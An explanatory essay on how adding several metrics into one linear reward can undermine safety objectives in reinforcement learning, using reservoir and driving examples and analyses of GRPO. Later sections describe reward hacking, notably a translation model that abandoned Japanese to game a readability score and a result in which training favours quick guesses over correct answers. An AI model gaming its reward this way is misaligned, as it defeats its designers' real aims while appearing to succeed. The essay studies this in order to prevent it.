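# Adding several metrics into one linear reward, and what happens to safety objectives

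## From several metrics to one reward

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Most tasks worth automating involve getting several things right at once, so designers usually score the agent on each one separately and add the scores into a single reward. How they add the scores largely determines how safely the trained agent behaves.

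An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: for every situation, the policy gives a probability for each available action. As the agent acts it collects a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the return is their total. For tasks with no natural end, designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total stays finite:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

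Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. The reward at a single step matters only through its contribution to the return, so a well-trained agent will take a small loss now for a larger gain later.

A metric is a measured quantity used to score the agent's behaviour, and a designer may have several, m₁ to mₖ. An objective is something the designer wants, whether or not any metric measures it. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Its operators want power, enough water for irrigation, and no floods. Storing more water helps the farmers but makes flooding more likely, so the operators have to compromise. A self-driving car poses the same kind of problem with more objectives.

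Suppose, with invented scores out of 10 where higher is better, that the reservoir's operators can choose among three policies.

| Policy | Power | Flood safety | Sum of scores | Total shortfall from (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

C is a bad choice whatever the priorities, since A yields as much power and more flood safety. The scores alone don't determine whether A or B is better. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy is better on one metric without being worse on another, so A and B are Pareto optimal here and C is not. Hayes and colleagues describe this as a partial ordering, in which only some pairs of policies have a clear winner, so finding a single best policy requires extra information about priorities.

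### The weighted sum

Scalarisation supplies that information. It is any rule that turns a list of metric scores into one number. Taking the lowest score is a scalarisation, and so is taking the median. The most common choice, according to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), is the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation:

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Each weight wᵢ is the fixed amount that one extra unit of metric i adds to R. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so only the ratios between weights matter. These ratios are exchange rates between metrics. If power has weight 1 and flood safety has weight 3, giving up one point of flood safety increases R as long as the policy gains more than three points of power in return.

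Weights in a sum express trade-offs, so a surplus on one indicator can offset a deficit on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, warns against reading weights as statements of importance, as people tend to do. The trade-off rate is also constant, so losing the last point of flood safety lowers the reward by the same amount as losing the first. People living below the dam would probably mind losing the last point more.

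With a weighted sum, a designer can combine the metrics at each step and then total the result over time, or total each metric over time and then combine the totals. Both orders give the same answer because they use only addition and multiplication by constants. A task with several metrics and fixed weights therefore becomes an ordinary task with one reward. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists this equivalence among its standard examples, and Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give it as the reason the method is simple to implement.

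With a non-linear rule, combining the scores each day and adding up the results generally doesn't give the same answer as combining the accumulated totals. For example, suppose the rule is "use the lower of the two scores", and an agent scores (1, 0) on Monday and (0, 1) on Tuesday. The rule gives 0 for each day, which adds up to 0, but it gives 1 when applied to the two-day totals of (1, 1). Vamplew and colleagues note that a non-linear rule has to work on the accumulated totals, and that this complicates the algorithms.

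### Distance from an ideal

Some designers think in terms of shortfalls. They set an ideal score for each metric and ask how far the agent falls short of it. The unweighted distance is the sum of those shortfalls, all counted equally:

D = (ideal₁ − m₁) + (ideal₂ − m₂) + … + (idealₖ − mₖ)

This looks like a different approach, perhaps a more careful one, because it starts from a picture of perfect behaviour. It is the unweighted sum again. Collecting terms gives

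D = (ideal₁ + … + idealₖ) − (m₁ + … + mₖ)

and the first bracket is a constant that no policy can change. Making D as small as possible is therefore the same as making the sum of the scores as large as possible. In the table the two columns always add to 20, and both put A first, then B, then C.

The equivalence holds only if no score exceeds its ideal. Suppose the operators decide that 8 is all the power they need and count only shortfalls. Policy A now has a shortfall of 0 on power and 7 on flood safety, for a total of 7. Policy B has shortfalls of 2 and 4, for a total of 6. Policy B is therefore closer to the ideal, but Policy A still has the higher sum because the sum counts power beyond 8.

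The equivalence also depends on adding the shortfalls, and "distance from the ideal" can be measured in other ways. The Chebyshev rule, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* describes, takes only the largest weighted gap from an ideal point. With the ideal back at (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest gap is 7 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C, so B wins.

An optimizer minimizes a cost, such as a distance, and maximizes a reward. Choosing one form over the other makes very little difference. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which examines common errors in reward design, presents its lessons as applying to cost functions and performance metrics too.

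### Two meanings of "unweighted"

An "unweighted" safety metric may be one that enters the sum with a weight of one, like every other metric, or one that nobody gave a weight, which in effect gives it a weight of zero. The two meanings are easy to confuse in conversation, and they cause different problems.

The default is often an unweighted sum, in which every weight is one. TRL, a software library for training language models, gives each reward function a weight of 1.0 unless the user specifies weights, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. Most composite indicators also use equal weights. JRC's *Step 5*, a set of slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the usual justifications, including that equal weights are easy to communicate and that stakeholders could not agree on anything else.

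Those are reasons of convenience, but according to the OECD handbook, equal weighting still implies that all the variables are "worth" the same, and it can hide the lack of any evidence for that. The effect of a weight of one also depends on the units. If flood safety is scored out of 100 instead of 10 and both weights stay at one, policy B beats A by 66 to 40, even though nothing about the reservoir has changed. The handbook therefore advises putting indicators on a common scale before adding them. It also warns about double counting, where two metrics track the same underlying thing and that thing gets both their weights.

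So a safety metric with a weight of one does affect the reward, but how much it counts against the other metrics may depend only on how each happened to be measured. The agent will improve safety when doing so doesn't lower the other metrics, and will sacrifice it whenever that raises another metric by more. In the table, A has a poor flood score but still beats B by one point in the sum. B scores higher once the weight on flood safety is above 4/3.

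Omitting an objective gives it a weight of zero, so the agent has no incentive to improve safety, even when doing so wouldn't reduce power. With flood safety left out, A and C both score 10, and training might produce either. If A gave slightly less power, say 9.9, training would favour C. Changing the weight on power can't fix this, because A produces no more power than C in either case.

The contrast follows from a classical result that any policy maximising the weighted sum is Pareto optimal when every weight is strictly positive. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) credits this condition to a 1999 textbook by Miettinen. A weight of zero removes the guarantee, which is how C can maximise the sum without being Pareto optimal. The guarantee is modest even when it holds, since A is Pareto optimal and still floods the valley.

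The remedies also differ. A badly weighted metric needs a better weight. For an omitted objective, someone has to notice that it is missing, and it may need a metric before it can have a weight. An omission can be harmless if the missing objective happens to move with something in the sum. For example, if floods wrecked the turbines, a reward for power alone would discourage floods. But relying on this would be relying on luck unless somebody checked that it was true of the reservoir.

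### Why designers use one number

Designers add everything they care about into one reward mainly because, as Hayes and colleagues observe, most algorithms for this kind of problem optimise a single objective. For the reservoir, that reward might include a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power at each step and a small penalty whenever irrigation demand goes unmet. The designer trains the agent, looks at what it does, changes the numbers and trains again until the behaviour seems acceptable. A single number also lets the designer rank all policies, since for any two, either one scores higher or they tie.

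A weighted sum is also easy to read. Anyone can see from the weights how much the agent gains or loses for each metric, and a designer can state the weights as percentages. A rule with thresholds or products takes more explaining.

Adding separate metrics also makes debugging easier, because a designer can watch each one during training. TRL logs the average and spread of each reward function alongside the total, so a designer can see if the safety term falls while the total rises. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, concedes that a weighted sum has no theoretical advantage over a single reward function, but finds that separate parts make the reward easier to specify in practice. Williams scored a language model's answers on a dozen or so principles and fitted the weights to human preference data. Only the principle against sycophancy, meaning flattery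 of the user, got a negative weight, because the answers people had preferred were more sycophantic. Since the principle had its own term, a designer could set its weight to zero or above without collecting feedback again.

The debugging advantage lasts only as long as the parts stay separate. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. If the agent has learned only a total value, its records might show that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.45 units, which explains very little. Separate values might show that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%, a trade-off that a person can dispute. Hayes and colleagues also object to the cycle of adjusting the reward and retraining. They call it semi-blind because it samples only a few of the possible rewards, and they object that it leaves engineers making trade-offs that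 belong to someone else, such as the government responsible for the reservoir.

Some researchers argue that a single reward is enough in principle. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is sufficient to account for intelligence, and held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that it can, but deny that such combinations are adequate. They argue that a linear weighting limits which solutions an agent can find, and that some preferences, such as a strict order of priority among objectives, have no scalar form. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the claim that all goals amount to maximising one cumulative reward, and counts multiple objectives, constraints and attitudes to risk among the standard challenges to it. This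 dispute is about what an ideal reward could express. Even if a perfect single reward exists, a designer has no particular reason to think it is the sum of the metrics at hand.

That sum is a proxy reward, which the agent receives as a stand-in for the true objective. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines "worse" relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. If operators run the reservoir under policy B today, and the people below the dam prefer B to policy A, then an agent that switches to A makes things worse while raising its reward from 12 to 13.

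## A driving agent scored by an unweighted sum

Imagine a self-driving car with five metrics, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. Progress is the share of the route that the car covers. Speed-keeping, lane-centring and smoothness describe how well it holds the target speed, stays in the middle of the lane and avoids jolting its passengers. The safety metric is the share of trips without a collision. Training could produce either of two policies, one cautious and one brisk, with these invented scores:

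| Metric | Cautious | Brisk | Cautious shortfall | Brisk shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Speed-keeping | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Lane-centring | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Smoothness | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Trips without a collision | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Total | 4.2499 | 4.81 | 0.7501 | 0.19 |

The cautious policy crashes once in 10,000 trips and the brisk policy once in 100. A taxi making 20 trips a day would crash about every 500 days under the cautious policy and every five days under the brisk one. The unweighted distance from the ideal is 0.7501 for the cautious policy and 0.19 for the brisk one, so the brisk policy scores much better even though it crashes 100 times as often.

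Most of the margin comes from progress and speed-keeping, where the brisk policy is ahead by 0.18 and 0.27. Lane-centring and smoothness add another 0.12, for a total of 0.57. The brisk policy is behind by only 0.0099 on safety. Even if the cautious policy never crashed, its distance would be 0.75 and its total score would still be lower.

Real driving rewards can combine much the same terms. In *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues (2023) examined the reward of a driving simulator called DeepDrive Zero. At its intersection, the reward was a linear combination of distance, arrival, g-force, jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), collisions and lane violations. Among the baseline agents in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the fastest on average had a weighted reward for speed, collisions, lane-centring and steering smoothness, and its collision rate was 0.293.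 An agent with a simple collision penalty had a lower rate of 0.083 but covered only about a quarter of its route.

### The weight that reverses the ranking

Now give safety a weight w and leave the other four weights at one. The distances become

cautious: 0.75 + 0.0001w

brisk: 0.18 + 0.01w

The two policies score the same when 0.0099w = 0.57, so w = 0.57 / 0.0099, or about 57.6. The cautious policy scores higher than the brisk one only when w is above that value.

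This threshold applies only to these two policies, and it isn't a recommended weight. Suppose training also produced a policy that drives exactly like the brisk one but crashes once in 1,000 trips. The cautious policy would outscore it only with a safety weight above 0.57 / 0.0009, or about 633. Whether the cautious policy should be preferred depends on how bad a crash is compared with many slow trips.

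Raising safety weights can change behaviour in the intended direction. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a simulated driving task whose hazards included grass and potholes. Agents did better on both hazards when the two safety weights exceeded the default weight than when all three weights were one.

### Exchange rates

As at the reservoir, the exchange rate between two metrics is the ratio of their weights. If safety falls by a and progress rises by b, the reward stays the same when

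weight on progress × b = weight on safety × a

so b / a is the weight on safety divided by the weight on progress. In the plain sum that ratio is 1. If one more trip in 100 ends in a crash, the safety score falls by 0.01, and one percentage point of progress makes up for it. On a 10-kilometre route, that is 100 metres. Put another way, a crash costs as much reward as one trip with no progress at all. Few people would accept that rate if someone put it to them directly, but it never appears in the reward, so a designer can adopt it without noticing. A safety weight of 57.6 makes a crash as costly as 57.6 trips without progress, which is still very cheap if the crash kills somebody.

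Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues argue in *Evaluation and Decision Models* that a weighted sum is used properly only if its weights are conversion rates between the criteria. Asking people how important each criterion is won't produce such weights, they argue, because the question ignores the scales on which the criteria are measured. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the default reward for a simulated racing task weights overtaking and collisions equally, at 0.5 each. One unit of overtaking therefore offsets one unit of collision, and what that means on the track depends on how the simulator measures each.

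### Units as hidden weights

Suppose the designers switch to reporting collisions per 100 trips, which they might find easier to read. The ideal is now 0. The cautious policy has 0.01 collisions per 100 trips and the brisk policy has 1. With the other shortfalls unchanged, the distances are

cautious: 0.75 + 0.01 = 0.76

brisk: 0.18 + 1 = 1.18

and the cautious policy wins. Every weight is still one, and neither policy drives any differently. The new unit multiplied the safety shortfall by 100, exactly as a weight of 100 would have done. Counting collisions per 10 trips would leave the brisk policy ahead. The ranking changes at about 58 trips, which is the threshold weight again.

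When a metric's units change, its weight has to change to match if the preference is to stay the same. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that a car buyer who starts measuring acceleration times in minutes instead of seconds has to multiply the weight on acceleration by 60.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) gives an example in which a car's decision could depend on the unit used for speed. A passenger with back pain gives speed, cost saving and comfort weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which the example treats as the importance of each. At a speed bump, braking scores (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating scores (5, −0.2, −1). The weighted sums are 1 and 0, so the car brakes. The example gives no unit for speed. If the unit were metres per second, changing it to kilometres per hour would multiply the speed scores by 3.6. Accelerating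 would then win by 1.3 to about 0.9, even though the passenger's back pain and stated priorities had not changed.

Even when every metric is on a scale from 0 to 1, the choice of what 0 stands for acts as a weight. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a UK government manual on decisions with several criteria, warns that common numerical scales can give the "intuitive but incorrect message" that people can simply add the scores. In the driving example, a safety score of 0 means a crash on every trip. No developer would consider such a car, so all the realistic policies score close to 1. If 0 meant one crash in 100 trips, the cautious policy would score 0.99 and the brisk policy 0. The gap between them would be the same as when safety is measured in collisions per 100 trips, and the cautious policy would win.

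The OECD handbook also notes that when indicators are weighted equally, a dimension with more indicators gets more weight overall. Four of the five driving metrics describe the trip's speed and comfort, and one describes safety. If the designers averaged those four into a single ride score, the brisk policy's advantage would shrink from 0.57 to 0.1425. A safety weight of about 14.4 would then be enough to reverse the ranking.

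*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests expressing every metric in money, so that designers can add them without weights. The conversion to money would then determine how much of one metric offsets another, and people could at least see and argue about those rates.

### Scaling by range or by standard deviation

Designers can also rescale each metric using the scores they have observed. Scaling by range subtracts the lowest observed score and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest, so every metric runs from 0 to 1 within the group. Scaling by standard deviation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the average. Both methods remove the original units, so the scaled scores are the same whether designers count collisions per trip or per 100 trips.

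Neither method removes the hidden weights. With only the two driving policies in the group, scaling by range gives the brisk policy 1 on four metrics and 0 on safety, and gives the cautious policy the opposite, so the brisk policy wins by 4 to 1. Safety counts for more than it did, because a safety weight above 4 would now reverse the ranking, compared with 57.6 before. But the scaling also makes a gap of 0.05 in smoothness count as much as a gap of 0.27 in speed-keeping, although nobody chose that weighting.

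The result also depends on which policies are in the group. Suppose the group gains a reckless policy that nobody would use, which matches the brisk one except that it crashes once in 10 trips. The range of safety scores grows from 0.0099 to 0.0999, and the scaled gap between cautious and brisk shrinks from 1 to about 0.1, so a crash counts about a tenth as much when comparing those two. Putting the cautious policy ahead now takes a safety weight of about 40, or about 39 if the scores are scaled by standard deviation instead. The agent keeps producing new policies during training, so if the designers keep updating the scaling, the trade-offs between metrics will keep changing.

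Bouyssou and colleagues found this effect in the case of a Belgian student who compared 14 used sports cars on cost, acceleration, pick-up, brakes and road-holding. They divided each score by the highest in the group and applied one set of weights. A Nissan Sunny scored −2.63, just ahead of a Peugeot 309 at −2.64. When they repeated the calculation with the same data and weights but only the four cars on the student's shortlist, the Peugeot scored −2.876 and beat the Nissan, which scored −2.890.

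According to the OECD handbook, outliers can distort scaling by range, and scaling by standard deviation gives more influence to indicators with extreme values. Scaling by range can also widen the differences on a metric whose scores lie close together. That would help safety in the driving example, but it would also amplify any other metric with a narrow spread, even an unimportant one.

A fixed reference point, such as the worst level anyone is likely to encounter, stops the scores from shifting with the group. *Multi-criteria analysis* states that the ranking should be the same whether the end points are fixed or based on the group. This is true only if the designer adjusts the weights to match the scale, so the ranking can change if every weight is left at one.

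### Rare and severe harms

Safety is the brisk policy's highest score, at 0.99. A designer looking for weaknesses would probably start with smoothness, at 0.90, and might think safety needed little work. Any rare harm has this problem when its metric records frequency, because the score is already close to the ideal. Cutting crashes from one trip in 100 to one in 200 adds 0.005 to the reward, and eliminating them entirely would add 0.01 in total. Raising smoothness from 0.90 to 0.92 adds 0.02.

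More serious harms are usually rarer, so metrics that track them have even less influence on an unweighted sum. Suppose that one crash in 100 causes a serious injury under either policy, and that the designers replace the collision metric with the share of trips without a serious injury. The cautious policy now scores 0.999999 on this metric and the brisk one 0.9999. The weight needed to reverse the ranking rises a hundredfold, from 57.6 to about 5,758.

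Keeping the collision metric has a different drawback, since it counts every collision equally. The brisk policy would score 0.99 whether its crashes damaged bollards or killed cyclists. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the driving papers it reviewed simply add up the reward terms. It criticizes flat penalties for being the same for a minor low-speed collision as for hitting pedestrians at high speed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* makes a similar point about miles per collision.

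### Compensation

When a gain on one metric offsets a loss on another, decision analysts call it compensation. In a weighted sum, any large enough gain can do this. The OECD handbook gives the example of two countries scored on inequality, environmental degradation, income per person and unemployment. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both total 24, although living in them would be very different.

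In the driving example, good scores on other metrics can compensate for frequent crashes. A policy with perfect scores on the other four metrics could crash on 75 trips in 100 and have a distance of 0.75, slightly better than the cautious policy's 0.7501. A real car that crashed so often wouldn't make perfect progress, but the scoring rule doesn't exclude this combination. A larger safety weight increases the penalty for a crash, but the other metrics can still offset it. With a safety weight of 1,000, a policy that was perfect on everything else could crash eight times as often as the cautious one and still score better.

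Some compensation is reasonable, because a car that could never accept extra risk in return for progress would never move. The Belgian student made trades too, but only after rejecting six of the 14 cars for poor brakes or road-holding, however good their engines were. Among the last few, he judged 0.7 seconds of acceleration to be worth about 500 euros. A weighted sum can represent his trades but not his rejections, which need something like a minimum score.

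### The independence condition

Adding scores also assumes that the value of doing well on one metric doesn't depend on the others. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in a 1976 book that *Multi-criteria analysis* credits as the first complete account of the field. The condition is called mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* defines it as requiring that trade-offs among any subset of the metrics "do not depend on the instantiations of the remaining attributes". If two outcomes differ only on that subset, the better one must stay better when the remaining metrics move to another level that both outcomes share. An additive score can represent the preferences if this condition holds and some technical requirements are met, but not if the condition fails.

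The test is whether someone can score an option on one criterion without knowing its scores on the others. The manual gives the example of a trifle, which fails because how much people enjoy it depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge as well as the amounts.

Driving seems to fail this test. Passengers would rather cover 80% of the route than 40% if neither trip ends in a crash, but they will hardly care if both end in a serious crash. The sum adds 0.4 for the extra progress in both cases. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* mentions an extreme case in which success means reaching the destination without a collision, so progress is worth nothing after a crash. Harms can also make each other worse. The OECD handbook cites laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together damaged plants far more than their separate effects would suggest. Speeding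 and following too closely might combine in the same way.

Independence is about preferences, so metrics can be correlated and still satisfy it. Progress and speed-keeping probably rise together, but a designer can still value each for its own sake. Metrics can conflict without violating the condition, too. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* reports that, in the chuckhole task, other cars bumped into the agent more often when it had slowed down in a chuckhole. This conflict makes the weights harder to choose, but it doesn't show that the value of avoiding a chuckhole depends on the number of bumps.

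Even when independence holds, the plain sum may be wrong. In theory, some additive score exists, but each metric may first need recoding so that equal steps have equal value. Bouyssou and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary interview in which a car buyer will pay 1,000 euros to cut the time over a kilometre from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds. Starting from 28.9 seconds, the buyer will pay the same amount for a cut of only 0.2 seconds. A sum of raw times would give every tenth of a second the same value.

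*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) criticises applications that justify an additive score by citing independence without mentioning the related assumptions about strength of preference. Those assumptions matter for a trained agent because training maximises the average score over many trips, which depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

*Multi-criteria analysis* lists merging as one remedy for criteria that aren't independent. The driving agent's designers could replace progress and safety with a single metric that counts progress only on trips without a collision. If the chance of a crash doesn't depend on how much progress a trip makes, the brisk policy would score about 0.97 on this metric and the cautious policy about 0.80. The brisk policy would still win because crashes would still be rare and each would lose it at most one trip's progress.

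## Why training favours the easiest metrics

When an agent does well on easy metrics and badly on important ones, the cause may be the reward or the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the policy during training. If the reward is highest for that behaviour, the problem is the reward. For example, the brisk car has a higher unweighted sum than the cautious one, so even a perfect optimiser would select it. The optimiser is the problem if training misses an attainable policy with a higher reward. With a safety weight of 1,000, the cautious policy scores far better than the brisk one, but training might still end at the brisk policy.

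Many papers use "objective" for whatever quantity training maximises, so they would call a faulty reward a fault in the objective.

Comparing the trained policy's reward with that of another policy the same model could follow can show whether the reward or the optimiser is at fault. The reward is at fault if the trained policy scores higher but behaves worse, and the optimiser is at fault if the trained policy scores lower. Better weights can repair a faulty reward, but they may do little about a faulty optimiser.

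### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much of the evidence comes from language models and an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.
2. A program or a second model scores each answer. If there are several metrics, designers usually add the scores into one total.
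3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage.

The algorithm also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as a model whose answers become more like those marked correct and less like the others.

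Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer:

| Answer | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.41 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.41 |

The correct long answer and the wrong short one get the same advantage. If the last answer had also been correct and short, the average reward would rise to 1.5 and the correct long answer would get an advantage of −1, so training would make it less likely. *GDEPO* (2026) derives that this can happen when a reward adds auxiliary scores to correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using a reward of this kind, which adds accuracy and format scores with equal weight.

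Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information about how far apart the total rewards are. *GDPO* (2026) points out that a group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2.

A metric on which every answer in the group scores the same has no effect on the update, because it adds the same amount to each total and to the average. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives a short proof. If the totals are all equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports this for a model that answered questions about driving scenes in groups of eight. By the end of 500 training steps, the scores within every group were identical. The paper suggests continuous scores or extra weight on questions about hazards. Continuous scores could help, but extra weight couldn't, because equal scores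 stay equal when multiplied by the same number.

The same problem arises when harms are rare. If engineers trained the brisk car in groups of eight trips, about 92% of the groups would contain no crash, and the safety metric would have no effect on the updates from those groups. For the cautious car, 99.9% of the groups would contain no crash.

### Influence grows with spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each metric influences the update when designers add the scores first. They measured influence as the correlation between a metric and the advantage, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. In a very large group, the correlation for metric i is

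(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the metric's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the metric's covariances with the other metrics. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. If the metrics are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ / σ.

If two uncorrelated metrics have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and each has a weight of one, their total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.10. The first metric's correlation with the advantage is therefore 1 / 5.10, or about 0.20, and the second's is 5 / 5.10, or about 0.98. The update follows the second metric almost exactly, even though the weights are equal.

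By the same calculation, a safety metric loses influence as crashes become rarer. Suppose progress varies between trips with a standard deviation of 0.1 and is uncorrelated with crashes. At one crash in 100 trips, the collision metric also has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so each metric has a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage. At one crash in 10,000, the collision metric's standard deviation is only 0.01, and its correlation with the advantage falls to about 0.10.

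The division in step 3 rescales the whole total, so it doesn't cause this imbalance. Ichihara and colleagues derived the same correlation for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but skips the division.

The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each metric separately within the group and then adds the results. If the K metrics are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two metrics.

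The imbalance can be a fault in the reward or in the optimiser, depending on where the spread comes from. If the spread comes from real differences between answers, a metric with a wide spread contributes more to the differences in the sum. The update then follows the sum correctly, and any fault is in the reward. If the spread comes from noise, it can obscure useful information from the other metrics. Ichihara and colleagues tested a noisy case with 50 options, each with a hidden value. Each of three rewards equalled this value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also subtracted a tenth of the first. On average, all three rewards ranked the options in the same order, so there was nothing to trade off. GRPO still found good options more slowly than MO-GRPO did, which points to a fault in the optimiser.

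### The translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues also trained three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One metric scored accuracy and another scored readability, and the reward was their sum. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that took no part in the training, compared the translations with those from before training. The sums in this table come from adding the two reported scores:

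| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
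| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The readability metric gave higher scores to text without difficult Japanese words, and Llama eventually stopped using Japanese characters altogether. In place of one translation, it wrote an English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

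Ichihara and colleagues present the reward hacking as a weakness of GRPO. I read it as a fault in the reward, because GRPO achieved a higher sum than MO-GRPO on every model. MO-GRPO avoided the hacking because standardising the metrics changed their effective weights, which gave more influence to accuracy, the metric with the narrower spread. In support of this reading, the hacking also disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues fixed each metric's average and standard deviation in advance, using older translation data.

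Larger groups made GRPO's result worse. As the group size rose from two to six, Sarashina's readability increased from 0.77 to 0.87 but its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. That makes sense if the reward is the problem, since larger groups give the optimiser a better estimate of what raises the sum.

Fixing the metric also worked. In a similar experiment with Chinese, the share of Llama's outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after GRPO. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language cut that share to 1.2%. With the penalty, GRPO's win rate was 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

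Ichihara and colleagues warn that giving metrics equal influence can be a problem when their priorities differ, as with safety and style. Standardising each metric doesn't always improve results either. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) compared plain GRPO with GDPO, which standardises each reward separately. With three rewards, GDPO was more accurate on new problems, at 0.446 against 0.397. With four, GRPO scored 0.521 and 0.517 in two runs and GDPO scored 0.517 and 0.515.

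### When a quick guess has the higher sum

A metric can also win because it is easier to satisfy. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, proved this for a simple model with two metrics, which they call channels. The primary metric is the one that matters most, such as correctness. The auxiliary metric is an extra, such as brevity. Each is either satisfied or not, and the model chooses among three actions:

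- A null action satisfies neither metric.
- A quick guess is always short, and is correct with probability η.
- A careful attempt is both correct and short with probability η. Otherwise it is long, and it is then correct with probability ρ.

So η measures how compatible the two metrics are, and ρ measures how often a long attempt succeeds. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Sum of scores | Quick guess | Careful attempt |
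|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Short only | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| Correct only | 1 | 0% | 81% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | 9% |
| Average sum | | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Share correct | | 10% | 91% |

The careful attempt is correct nine times as often, but the quick guess has the higher average because it always gets its one point, while the careful attempt fails 9% of the time.

Li and colleagues give a general formula for the difference. If f is the rule that combines the two scores, the quick guess leads by

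(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

where f(1,0) is the reward for satisfying one metric and f(0,0) is the reward for satisfying neither. For the plain sum this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, which matches the table. The lead is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Even a careful attempt that succeeded 99% of the time would trail slightly.

Their first theorem states that GRPO then makes the quick guess ever more likely, with its probability approaching 1. The conditions are:

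- The combining rule is symmetric, so swapping the two scores doesn't change the reward.
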